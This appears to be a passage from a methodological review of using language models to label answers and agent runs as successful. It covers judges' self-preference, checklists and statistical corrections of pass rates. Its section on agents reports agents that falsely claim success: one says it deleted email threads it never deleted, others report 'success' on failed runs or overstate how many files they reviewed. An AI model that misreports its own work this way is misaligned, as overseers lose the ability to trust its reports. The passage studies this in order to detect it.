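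They also compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both models had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. These comparisons suggest that differences in difficulty explain a good part of the original ratio of 20, but GPT-5 still accepted its own failures much more often than comparable failures by the other models. The control isn't perfect, since two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs, one of which may be easier to see.

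### The dispute over earlier measurements

Most earlier studies asked judges to choose the better of two answers instead of marking one answer right or wrong. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked whether judges' preferences for their own answers were justified. They had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The researchers looked at the questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly, and called a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate if that answer was correct and harmful if it was wrong.

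When the strongest models preferred their own answers, the preference was usually legitimate. On MATH-500, this was true of about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's self-preferences. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

Those two figures are compatible because a strong model is usually right. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 96 of 100 such pairs. If it always chose its own answer, 96% of its preferences would be legitimate, even if it could not tell which answer was correct. The share of legitimate preferences depends on the model's accuracy, much as precision does, so it is a poor measure of how well the model judges its own mistakes.

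The 86% is hard to interpret for another reason. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that studies of harmful self-preference look only at questions the judge got wrong. A model that can't solve a question often struggles to judge anyone's answer to it. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time, and the study will record a harmful self-preference of 50%.

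They removed this confound by changing which model wrote the wrong answer. The judge first chose between its own wrong answer and a better one from a second model. The researchers then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the better answer, and asked the judge again. Self-preference is the judge's probability of voting for its own wrong answer minus its probability of voting for the third model's.

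| Judge and task | Probability of voting for its own wrong or worse answer | Excess over another model's wrong or worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma-2-27B, MMLU | 43.2% | 0.9 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for all but 10.4% of the self-preference measured in the original way. About half of the results remained statistically significant, and 44% showed no self-preference or a preference for the other model's answer. The paper's abstract words the main figure differently, but its introduction and conclusion both attribute about 90% of the effect to the control.

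This is strong evidence that earlier studies exaggerated self-preference, but the 10.4% is an average over very different judges. About a third of the effect remained for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH-500 and for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, and seven of the eleven judges still showed significant self-preference on MMLU. More of the effect tended to remain for larger models, which matches the trend Chen and colleagues found. But some of these estimates are based on very few questions (20 for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH-500), because strong models make few mistakes.

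The control could also fail if the third model's wrong answer was less believable than the judge's own. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. This check removes much of the advantage that a judge's own answer gets from matching the judge's false belief.

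Pombal and colleagues use a ratio that compares the judge's failures with other models' failures, which avoids part of this problem. But different models fail on different questions, so the paper's comparison on tests that both the judge and other models failed is more convincing than the ratio. Together, the two studies suggest that most judges favour their own wrong answers only a little, while a few strong ones do so considerably.

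Reasoning before a verdict may not remedy self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned first. But with the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results, and Qwen models often became more self-preferring. On IFEval, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a reasoning budget raised its accuracy as a judge from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. The ratio can rise even when a judge accepts fewer wrong answers from every model, including itself, if it improves more on other models' answers than on its own. Reasoning may therefore give better labels, but it doesn't make a comparison between models fair.

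### When other judges supply the standard

Without true labels, researchers can check whether a judge rates its own answers higher than other judges rate them. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) had eleven models answer questions about images. Each model then judged the answers from all eleven against a trusted reference, and together they made 1.74 million judgments.

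The score a judge gives a model depends on the quality of the model's answers, the judge's general leniency and any special treatment the judge gives that model. To isolate special treatment, the researchers subtracted the model's average across judges and the judge's average across models from each score, then added back the overall average. The remainder was positive for all eleven models when they judged themselves, with an average of 2.6 points. The weakest model gained the most, at 12.9 points, and the smallest gain was 0.5 points.

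Differences in general leniency were much larger. The average pass rate was 40% for the strictest judge and 72% for the most lenient. Replacing one judge with another can therefore change a score far more than removing self-preference would.

The method may also mistake ordinary judging errors for self-preference. Suppose judge *i* treats every model alike. Its pass rate for model *j* is then FPR*ᵢ* + *Jᵢaⱼ*, and subtracting the averages leaves

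(*Jᵢ* − average *J*) · (*aⱼ* − average *a*).

This is positive when a poor judge marks a weak model or a good judge marks a strong one. Better solvers tend to be better judges, so most models would get a positive result when marking themselves, even without self-preference. For example, a judge whose J is 0.3 below average and whose own accuracy is 14 points below average would appear to favour itself by 4.2 points. This could explain part of the 12.9 points for the weakest model, though probably not all of it. Measuring the judges' FPRs against true labels would settle the question.

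*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in medicine, though it measured rankings. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, then each ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written which. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, from 0.32 positions for one of the Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

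The same judges also scored the answers from 0 to 5. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Terra probably scores every model's answers strictly, including its own. Whether a model scores its own answers higher or lower than other judges do therefore doesn't establish whether it favours them.

How often a judge ranks its own answer above another is also a misleading measure of self-preference. The two Qwen models did so in only 30% and 19% of comparisons because their answers were weak, but both ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. Ansari and colleagues have not finished checking the rankings against those of physicians, so it is unclear whether the models overrated their own answers or the other judges underrated them.

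Self-preference was tiny in *M-GATE*, a language benchmark by Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026). Three small judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compared an English sentence with a version that a model had translated into another language and back, and scored from 1 to 5 how well the meaning had survived. Judges gave models from their own company an extra 0.025 points on average, almost entirely because of the Google judge. The effect was negligible or not statistically significant for the other two. When a judge scored its own translations, the average gain was 0.035 points. The judges saw both English sentences, and usually an explanation of the meaning to preserve, which probably left less room for subjective judgement.

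Some judges seem to be harder on their own replies than on those of other models. Pombal and colleagues also tested their judges on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with many subjective criteria, using the majority vote of five judges as the standard. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly accepted 17% of the criteria that its own replies failed and 24% of those that unrelated models' replies failed, a ratio of 0.71. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 on HealthBench and gave itself a relative bonus of about 4.6 points out of 100. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.34, so a judge's self-preference on one task is not a safe guide to its behaviour on another.

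### Familiar text and self-recognition

One proposed cause is that judges prefer familiar text. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each next word. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. Wataoka and colleagues, cited by Ansari and colleagues, found that judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did.

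If familiarity fully explained why a judge favours its own answers, the judge would treat equally familiar answers from other models the same way. Pombal and colleagues tested this with nine open models by comparing outputs within the same quarter of the perplexity range. In the most familiar quarter, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but only 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. This suggests that familiarity isn't the whole cause on programming tasks, although it could still be, because a judge's own text may be the most familiar within that quarter. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

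A judge might favour its own work because it recognises it. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine models whether they had written each output, and on LiveCodeBench the answers were closely related to self-preference. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for programs they had written but did not recognise. On IFEval the difference was small (1.16 against 1.09).

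This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. A judge may both label a program as its own and accept it because the program follows the approach the judge would take. Panickssery and colleagues found early support for the recognition theory in a study of news summaries. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated that work with their control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for their own.

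In the medical study, telling the judges which model had written each answer didn't strengthen self-preference either. The average effect fell from 1.24 positions to 1.15, so self-preference evidently didn't depend on the judges being told which answers were theirs. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference, so the criteria were not responsible. The judges may instead have favoured a style or a standard of quality that had also shaped their own answers.

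Output length may also matter. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of each judge's own outputs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Longer programs may be harder to check, but that should also be true of other models' programs.

### Which results apply to success labels

| Study | What the judge decided | Standard | Relevance to success labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pombal and colleagues, IFEval and LiveCodeBench | Whether an output met one criterion | A program | Direct |
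| Teja and colleagues | Whether an answer matched a reference | Other judges | Direct, but the size is uncertain |
| Pombal and colleagues, HealthBench | Whether a reply met one criterion, often subjective | A vote of five judges | Partial |
| Chen and colleagues | Which of two answers was better | Answer keys and tests | The type of error carries over, but not its size |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Which of two answers was better | Answer keys, tests or other judges | The need for a control carries over, but not the 10.4% |
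| Ansari and colleagues | The order of eight answers | Other judges | Weak |
| Burkert and colleagues | A score from 1 to 5 | Other judges | Weak |

A judge's preferences between answers are a poor guide to how much self-preference affects its correctness labels. A judge can rank its own answer too high among several correct ones without mislabelling any of them. Judges also seem to favour their own answers more when choosing between two. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found significantly more self-preference when judges compared two outputs than when they marked each output against the criteria.

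To test a judge on a particular task, a researcher needs wrong answers from the judge and from an unrelated model, preferably to the same questions and with the same wrong result. The judge labels all the answers without being told which model wrote them, and the researcher compares the false positive rates for the two models' answers. If the true rates are 30% and 20%, the researcher needs about 290 wrong answers from each model for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If both models are 60% accurate, this requires about 725 answers from each. Using the same questions for both models can reduce the number needed.

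A second judge from another model family can help separate self-preference from difficulty. Suppose the first judge accepts 30% of its own wrong answers and 20% of the other model's, while the second judge accepts 27% and 20% of the same two sets. About seven points of the first judge's ten-point difference then probably come from its own errors being harder to spot, and about three look like self-preference.

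Someone labelling the answers of only one model may not need this test, because the accuracy of a self-judge's labels depends on its TPR and FPR on its own answers, whatever the reason for its mistakes. The reason does matter when choosing a remedy. If the self-judge accepts many wrong answers because it favours its own answers, a judge from another family should do better, but if the errors are hard for every model to spot, changing the judge will help much less.

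## Labelling whole runs of an agent

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by clicking on web pages or changing records in a database. Whether it succeeded depends on the state it leaves behind. If a customer asks an agent to cancel a flight and refund the fare, the task succeeds only when the airline's database shows a cancelled booking and a refund.

An agent's run may not produce a final string to compare with an answer key, and several end states may be acceptable, such as a refund to either of the customer's two cards. A judge has to read a long record of messages, tool calls and screenshots, in which the decisive evidence may appear once or not at all. The record also tends to end with the agent's statement that the job is done, so the judge's input already includes the agent's own verdict of "correct".

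### False reports of success

In one case from *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota while cleaning up a Gmail account and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this a false success, meaning that the agent claims to have completed the task but the state of the environment shows that it hasn't.

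The larger of Advani's two datasets has 9,876 published runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service. A program marks a run as successful if the final state matches the task's specification. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by searching each closing message for certain phrases. A message with a phrase such as "successfully" and no admission of failure counted as a false success. A message with only a phrase such as "I cannot" counted as an honest failure, and the rest were ambiguous.

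| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer can check the state too. This may reduce false claims, though Advani cautions that a single domain isn't enough to establish that. Across models, false successes made up between 13% of failures (GPT-5.2) and 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking). Qwen3-Max-Thinking's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks that it had.

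The phrase search doesn't test whether the particular action reported in the message took place. An agent that truthfully reports a refund but books the wrong replacement flight would count as a false success. People who reviewed the full runs confirmed 92 of 100 false-success labels, so this is probably a modest problem. Some of the failures may be mislabelled too. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the next version of the benchmark revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including seven whose specified outcome was not the only correct one.

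Advani's second dataset comes from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so labelling their claims requires no phrase search, and tests check what the agents changed. Advani kept only the two agent designs that ever write "fail", running on older models such as GPT-4o. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a status, the agent had written "success".

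These percentages are shares of failed runs, so they are the FPR of the agent's own verdict. Advani's counts also imply 2,014 claims of success on AppWorld, of which 71% were false. On tau2-bench, 8,146 runs succeeded. If nearly all of them ended with a claim of success, only about 7% of the claims on that benchmark were false.

More recent models report more accurately in at least one setting. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tests agents on robot manipulation. Three configurations claimed success in 3 of 20, 13 of 38 and 11 of 41 failed attempts, and in 88% to 98% of successful ones, so J was between 0.61 and 0.83. The AppWorld agents' J was 0.24, since none of the runs that reported failure had passed.

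### What helps a judge detect them

Advani gave five judges about 300 of the tau2-bench runs and asked whether the agent had completed the user's task. Each judge returned a verdict and a confidence, which combine into a score. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that the judge's score marks a random false success as more suspicious than a random true success.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
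|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| Closing message removed | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Tool outputs only | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| True specification added | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | not tested | not tested |

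The checklist required the judge to verify five points, such as whether the tool results showed errors. "Tool outputs only" removed everything the agent wrote to the customer but kept the customer's requests and the tool calls. The true specification listed the expected actions, which the agent never saw.

Even the best AUROC, 0.640, corresponds to a J of only about 0.20. Removing the closing message raised the five judges' average the most, from 0.529 to 0.560. Removing all of the agent's prose raised it to 0.545, using the checklist left it unchanged, and judging turn by turn lowered it slightly. With about 100 runs of each kind, a single AUROC has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08, so none of these differences is certain.

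Adding the specification to the full record, which includes the closing message, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score as a judge from 0.576 to 0.632. Removing the closing message, without adding the specification, gave 0.640. Advani compares 0.640 with 0.632 and concludes that "judges do not lack information, they fail to use it", but those two conditions differ in both the specification and the closing message. Advani didn't test the specification with the closing message removed, which looks like the most promising combination.

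The question may also have lowered the scores. The original benchmark, *τ-bench* (2024), includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, count 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks as impossible in this way. If many of these tasks remain in tau2-bench, a judge might well answer that a correct refusal did not complete the user's task, which would lower the AUROC even if the judge had read the record carefully.

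The low figures also apply only to runs that end with a claim of success. The judges gave honest failures much higher failure scores than false successes, so they would do better on an ordinary mix of runs. On AppWorld, Advani reports a best AUROC of 0.54, but that test contained only failed runs, half of them false successes and half honest failures. A perfect judge would reject them all and score 0.5, so the figure does not measure whether judges can recognise success.

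Advani recommends a small text classifier instead of a judge. Trained on labelled tau2-bench runs, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks, but no more than 0.70 when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. Advani also reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. That comparison is unfair because the reported precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs used to test the classifier and about 45% of those used to test the judge. If a judge flags 10% of runs when 45% are false successes, it can find at most 22% of the false successes, and this judge found 13%. The classifier still has the better AUROC, but it needs labelled runs from the same domain.

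Newer work suggests that judges do better when they compare individual claims with the record. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real programming sessions. The paper's detector uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each checkable claim and look for evidence in the record. It reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports) of 93%, about 13 points higher than the same model given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. This task is easier than Advani's because the human labels are based on the same records that the detector reads.

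Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) leave even less to the judge in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review sets of files, and a program used the tool outputs to identify which files each agent had opened. The judge received that list and only had to classify how the agent described its coverage in its report. Twelve recent models left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the unopened files.

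A genuine record of a run can still mislead a judge. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop, received a forged success response, and finished without checking the order. A judge that trusts tool outputs would probably accept this run, so the final check should include the order itself.

### Agents that score their own steps

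A model can also label each step of a long run. *S³Gym* (2026) tests this with seven text-based games. At every step the model chooses an action and predicts its immediate reward, while the benchmark hides the true reward. Because the model predicts before it sees the result, this measures foresight more than the ability to review a finished step. The table covers seven models and 116,117 steps, and "agreement" means that the model correctly predicted whether the reward was positive.

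| Game | Agreement | Model too optimistic | Model too pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants vs. Zombies | 0.881 | 3.2% | 8.7% |
| Snake | 0.879 | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Tetris | 0.846 | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Nullify (arithmetic) | 0.827 | 17.0% | 0.4% |
| Minesweeper | 0.820 | 6.2% | 11.8% |
| Trust Evolution (repeated bargaining) | 0.665 | 29.1% | 4.4% |
| Chess (tracking pieces) | 0.496 | 36.5% | 13.9% |

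The higher agreement figures are partly due to the many steps with zero reward, since a model that always predicts zero would match the game's reward on all of them. Agreement was lowest in two games, one where the reward depended on an opponent's hidden strategy and one where it depended on the exact position of many pieces. In both games, most of the errors were overestimates of the reward.

Accurate self-scoring did not lead to better play. The models kept their scored steps, or a summary of them, as guidance for later games. The correlation between agreement during one stretch of play and the change in score at the next test was −0.01. Each test had only three games, so noise could hide a modest benefit. Still, the result is plausible, because a model can recognize a bad move without knowing which move would have been good.

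### Audits of rules and judges on the web

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' labels for 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks with the labels given by the benchmarks' own rules and by 12 judges. The most precise judge, GPT-4o with a text version of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a TPR of 83.1%. The rules had a higher precision, 83.8%, but a TPR of only 55.9%. Assuming that about 27% of the runs succeeded, which is the average of the rates in the paper, the FPR was about 13% for the judge and 4% for the rules. The judge therefore has the higher J, about 0.70 compared with 0.52, but the rules are still better for filtering training data.

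The judge's errors raise the measured success rate, while the rules' errors lower it. When GPT-4o was the agent on WebArena, a widely used set of simulated websites, its success rate was 42.3% according to the experts, 50.0% according to the judge and 25.6% according to the rules.

In one mislabelled run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the right cereal, put it in the basket and told the user what it had found, but never placed the order. The judge wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal and passed the run. A program that checked the shop's database for a new order would have rejected the run.

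Rules fail when the task allows an end state that their author didn't foresee. *AgentOccam* (2024) gives an early example, a WebArena task that asks for a draft email through a shop's contact form without saying whether to send it. The rule inspects the text in the form, but capable agents send the email, which empties the form, so they fail. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed 229 WebArena tasks that three agents had all failed and found that the task or its check was faulty in 134 of them.

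Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed the GPT-5.5 runs that the rules had rejected, and their corrections raised the measured success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. They didn't review the accepted runs, so their corrections could only raise the score. Their reviewers looked first at the state of the website, then at screenshots, action results and the final answer, and last at the agent's own notes, which could never override the other evidence. In one failed run, the agent entered the dates for a sales report but never ran it, yet recorded substantial progress in its notes. In seven of 102 failed runs, the agent reported that it was 100% complete.

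In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a model write the success criteria from the task alone, because a model that sees the run first tends to fit the criteria to it. A judge then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and trusts them over the agent's claims when the two conflict. It also checks separately for side effects, such as an unrequested item in the basket.

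On 106 runs that outside annotators had labelled, this judge had an FPR of 8% and an FNR of 31%, for a J of 0.61. An older judge built on GPT-4o had an FPR of 60% and a J of 0.28. Switching the older judge to GPT-5.2 raised its J to 0.54, though Rosset and colleagues say that a stronger model improves the older design only modestly. The new design's main advantage on these runs is its low FPR. Its FPR was 1% on the team's internal runs, but the team had refined it on those.

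Human labels of whole runs are uncertain too. Rosset and colleagues rejected 8 of 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had accepted. After reading the judge's reasoning, the Rosset team's own annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure.

Sometimes the record of a run doesn't contain the evidence needed to judge success. Two separate systems, both named VeriCUA, handle this differently. One *VeriCUA* (2026), trained to verify tasks on a desktop computer, opens the relevant programs to look for the evidence. The other *VeriCUA* (2026) abstains when a recording has no evidence for a requirement, and it never writes to the environment it checks. It needs tens of model and tool calls per run, so it suits filtering better than live use.

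### A checklist for one task

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes: "Return the water bottle from my delivered order, refund the card I paid with and tell me the amount. I'm keeping the lunch box." The bottle cost $18.50. Asking a judge whether the agent succeeded would risk the errors above, but most of the question can be split into conditions that a program can test.

| Condition | What the program tests |
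|---|---|
| The return exists | The order's status in the database after the run is "return requested" |
| It covers the right item | The list of returned items holds the bottle's ID and nothing else |
| The money goes to the right place | The refund method is the card that paid for the order |
| Nothing else changed | Every other record is the same before and after the run |
| The customer had a chance to object | A customer message comes between the agent's proposal and the return |
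| The amount is right | The refund stated in the closing message is exactly $18.50 |

The first four conditions follow Zhu and colleagues' advice on checking end states. The target should include every acceptable outcome, the check should cover records that should stay the same, and an agent shouldn't be able to reach the target by accident. If the customer had been happy with either the card or a gift voucher, the third condition would have to accept both.

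The judge still has to decide whether the customer actually agreed to the return and whether the closing message claims anything that didn't happen. For the first question, it needs only the proposal and the customer's reply. For the second, it should see the closing message beside the program's list of database changes. The second answer should have its own label. In *EnvOpt* (2026), an end-state check gave two runs the same full reward because both eventually delivered some audio clips, although one agent had falsely claimed an earlier delivery and the other had admitted that it failed.

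*TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, divides the work similarly. Programs check every goal except two subjective ones, which go to a judge. The programs' verdicts agreed with the judge's 99.87% of the time.

Before using the checklist, its author should try it on a few runs with known outcomes. A scripted correct run must pass. Runs must fail if the agent also returns the lunch box, exchanges the bottle instead of returning it, or does nothing. The do-nothing test matters most for requests the agent should refuse. Under the rules of *τ-bench*, a customer can return items from a delivered order only once. If this order already had a return, the correct end state would be an unchanged database, which an idle agent would also reach. The program should then also require that the agent looked up the order, and the judge should confirm that the agent told the customer why the return wasn't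 possible.

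## Checking the labels and correcting the score

Test runs with known outcomes show whether a checker handles the cases its author thought of. Someone has to label a sample of real answers by hand to learn how often a judge is wrong on them, and can then use the same labels to correct the score.

### Drawing and labelling a sample

The sample should be a random draw from the answers the judge has already labelled. The person labelling it sees the question, any trusted reference and the candidate answer, but not the judge's verdict or explanation. Explanations can sway people, as they did Rosset and colleagues' annotators. Their changes may have been right, but labels the judge has influenced are no longer an independent check on it. Rechecking only the disagreements also favours the judge, because every label that changes will then match the judge's. A fair recheck includes a random share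 of the agreements too.

The precision of the FPR estimate depends on the number of wrong answers in the sample. Suppose a labeller checks 100 answers, finds that ten are wrong, and disagrees with the judge once. The judge looks 99% accurate, but only the ten wrong answers count towards the FPR. If the disagreement was over a wrong answer that the judge accepted, the estimated FPR is 10%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 44.5%. If it was over a correct answer that the judge rejected, the estimate is 0%, with an interval from 0% to 31%. A judge with a true FPR of 20% would accept at most one of ten wrong answers 38% of the time.

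This uncertainty has little effect on the score of a model that is right 90% of the time, because the model produces few wrong answers. But if the same FPR range of 0.3% to 44.5% applies to a model that is right 20% of the time, and the judge accepts every correct answer, the measured pass rate could be anywhere from 20% to 56%.

Measuring an FPR of about 20% to within five points takes roughly 250 wrong answers, or 2,500 random answers from the stronger model. Oversampling can reduce the work. If the judge rejects few answers, labelling extra rejected ones helps to measure the FNR. To look for false acceptances, a researcher can label extra accepted answers that a second judge rejects.

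When an audit oversamples rejected answers, the false positive rate (FPR) should be calculated from weighted counts. Suppose the judge accepts 650 of 1,000 answers, and the labeller checks 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers, finding 12 wrong among the accepted and 91 wrong among the rejected. The unweighted counts give an FPR of 12 / 103, or 12%. But each accepted answer in the sample represents 6.5 answers and each rejected one represents 3.5. The weighted counts of wrong answers are therefore 78 and 318.5, which give an FPR of 78 / 396.5, or 20%.

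The interval also has to allow for related answers. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built 210 short science answers from known claims, so the correct labels were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked each answer against a list of ten claims. It wrongly marked 10.4% of the absent claims as present. With roughly 800 absent claims, the usual formula would give an interval of about ±2 points. But the judge's mistakes clustered by question, and when Zhu resampled whole questions, the interval ran from 5.5% to 15.5%. An audit with several answers to each question should also resample whole questions.

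### Correcting the pass rate

The pass rate equals FPR + *a* · (TPR − FPR), where *a* is the true accuracy. Subtracting the FPR from both sides and dividing by TPR − FPR gives

*a* = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a researcher has 1,200 answers from one model, labels a random 200 by hand, and runs the judge on all 1,200. Of the 200, 120 are correct and the judge accepts 114 of those, so the TPR is 0.95. The other 80 are wrong and the judge accepts 16, so the FPR is 0.20. The judge accepts 65% of the remaining 1,000 answers, so their corrected accuracy is (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 60%.

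If this calculation gives a number below 0 or above 1, either the samples are too small or the error rates don't apply to these answers.

The corrected score inherits uncertainty from all three inputs. Lee and colleagues, in their guide to reporting judge-based scores, give its variance as approximately

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *a*² · TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ ] / *J*²,

where *p* is the pass rate on *n* judged answers, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the hand sample. Here the terms in the brackets are 0.00023, 0.00032 and 0.00014. The largest comes from the FPR, which rests on only 80 answers. Dividing by 0.75² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.5 points, or a 95% interval of ±6.9. (Their published interval adds small-sample adjustments, which widen it slightly.)

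The researcher could have used the same data in other ways.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, uncorrected | 65% | ±3.0 points | The judge's errors cancel out |
| Hand labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 | The 200 answers are a random sample |
| Formula above | 60% | ±6.9 | The TPR and FPR are the same in both sets |
| Pass rate minus the judge's average error | 60% | ±5.4 | The average error is the same in both sets |
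| The same, with a tuned weight | 60% | ±4.8 | Both sets come from the same population |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval because it doesn't account for the judge's errors. If the true accuracy is 60%, the interval from 62% to 68% doesn't contain it, and judging more answers would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

The formula does no better than the hand labels alone, even though it also uses 1,000 judged answers, because it uses the hand labels only to estimate the two error rates. It doesn't use the estimate of accuracy they already provide, which is 120 correct answers out of 200. Dividing by a *J* of 0.75 also enlarges every sampling error by a third.

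Subtracting the judge's average error avoids both problems. The judge accepted 130 of the 200 answers when only 120 were correct, so it overstated the accuracy by five points, and the corrected accuracy is 65 − 5 = 60%. Only 22 of its 200 verdicts were wrong, so its average error varies less from sample to sample than the accuracy does. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Here it gives an estimate from 200 hand labels that is as precise as one from about 314 hand labels alone.

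The tuned version adjusts how much the judge counts:

accuracy in the hand sample + *λ* · (pass rate on the 1,000 − pass rate on the 200).

Setting *λ* to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the average-error method. The best value here is about 0.66, which makes the estimate from 200 labels as precise as one from nearly 400 labels without the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, the average-error method is more precise than the formula unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method beats the tuned version when the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts.

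The differences are much larger with a poor judge. The same paper tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, with 41 to 49 hand labels and judges whose *J* was between 0.14 and 0.46. The formula's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which gives almost no information, while the tuned method's were 27 to 30 points wide. But by the usual calculation, the hand labels alone would have given an interval of about 25 points, so these judges added little or nothing.

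Lee and colleagues work out when the formula beats hand labels alone, assuming unlimited judged answers and a judge that makes both kinds of error at the same rate. They find that *J* must be at least 0.71. At a *J* of 0.75, the model's accuracy must also lie between 26% and 74%, while at 0.9 it can be anywhere from 6% to 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot votes met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. A researcher with a weak judge may do better to leave it out and use the time to label more answers by hand.

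### Why each model and task needs its own audit

Unlike the average-error method, the formula allows the hand-labeled sample to have a different accuracy from the answers being scored. Suppose a second model is right 20% of the time, and the judge's TPR and FPR stay at 0.95 and 0.20. The judge then passes 35% of its answers. Subtracting the five-point error measured on the first model gives 30%, which is ten points too high, but the formula gives (0.35 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 20%. Lee and colleagues found the same in simulations and recommend the formula for this reason.

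The formula assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to another, but as earlier sections showed, they often change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the formula can then fail. Mistral Large judged answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

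| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned method, separate hand labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

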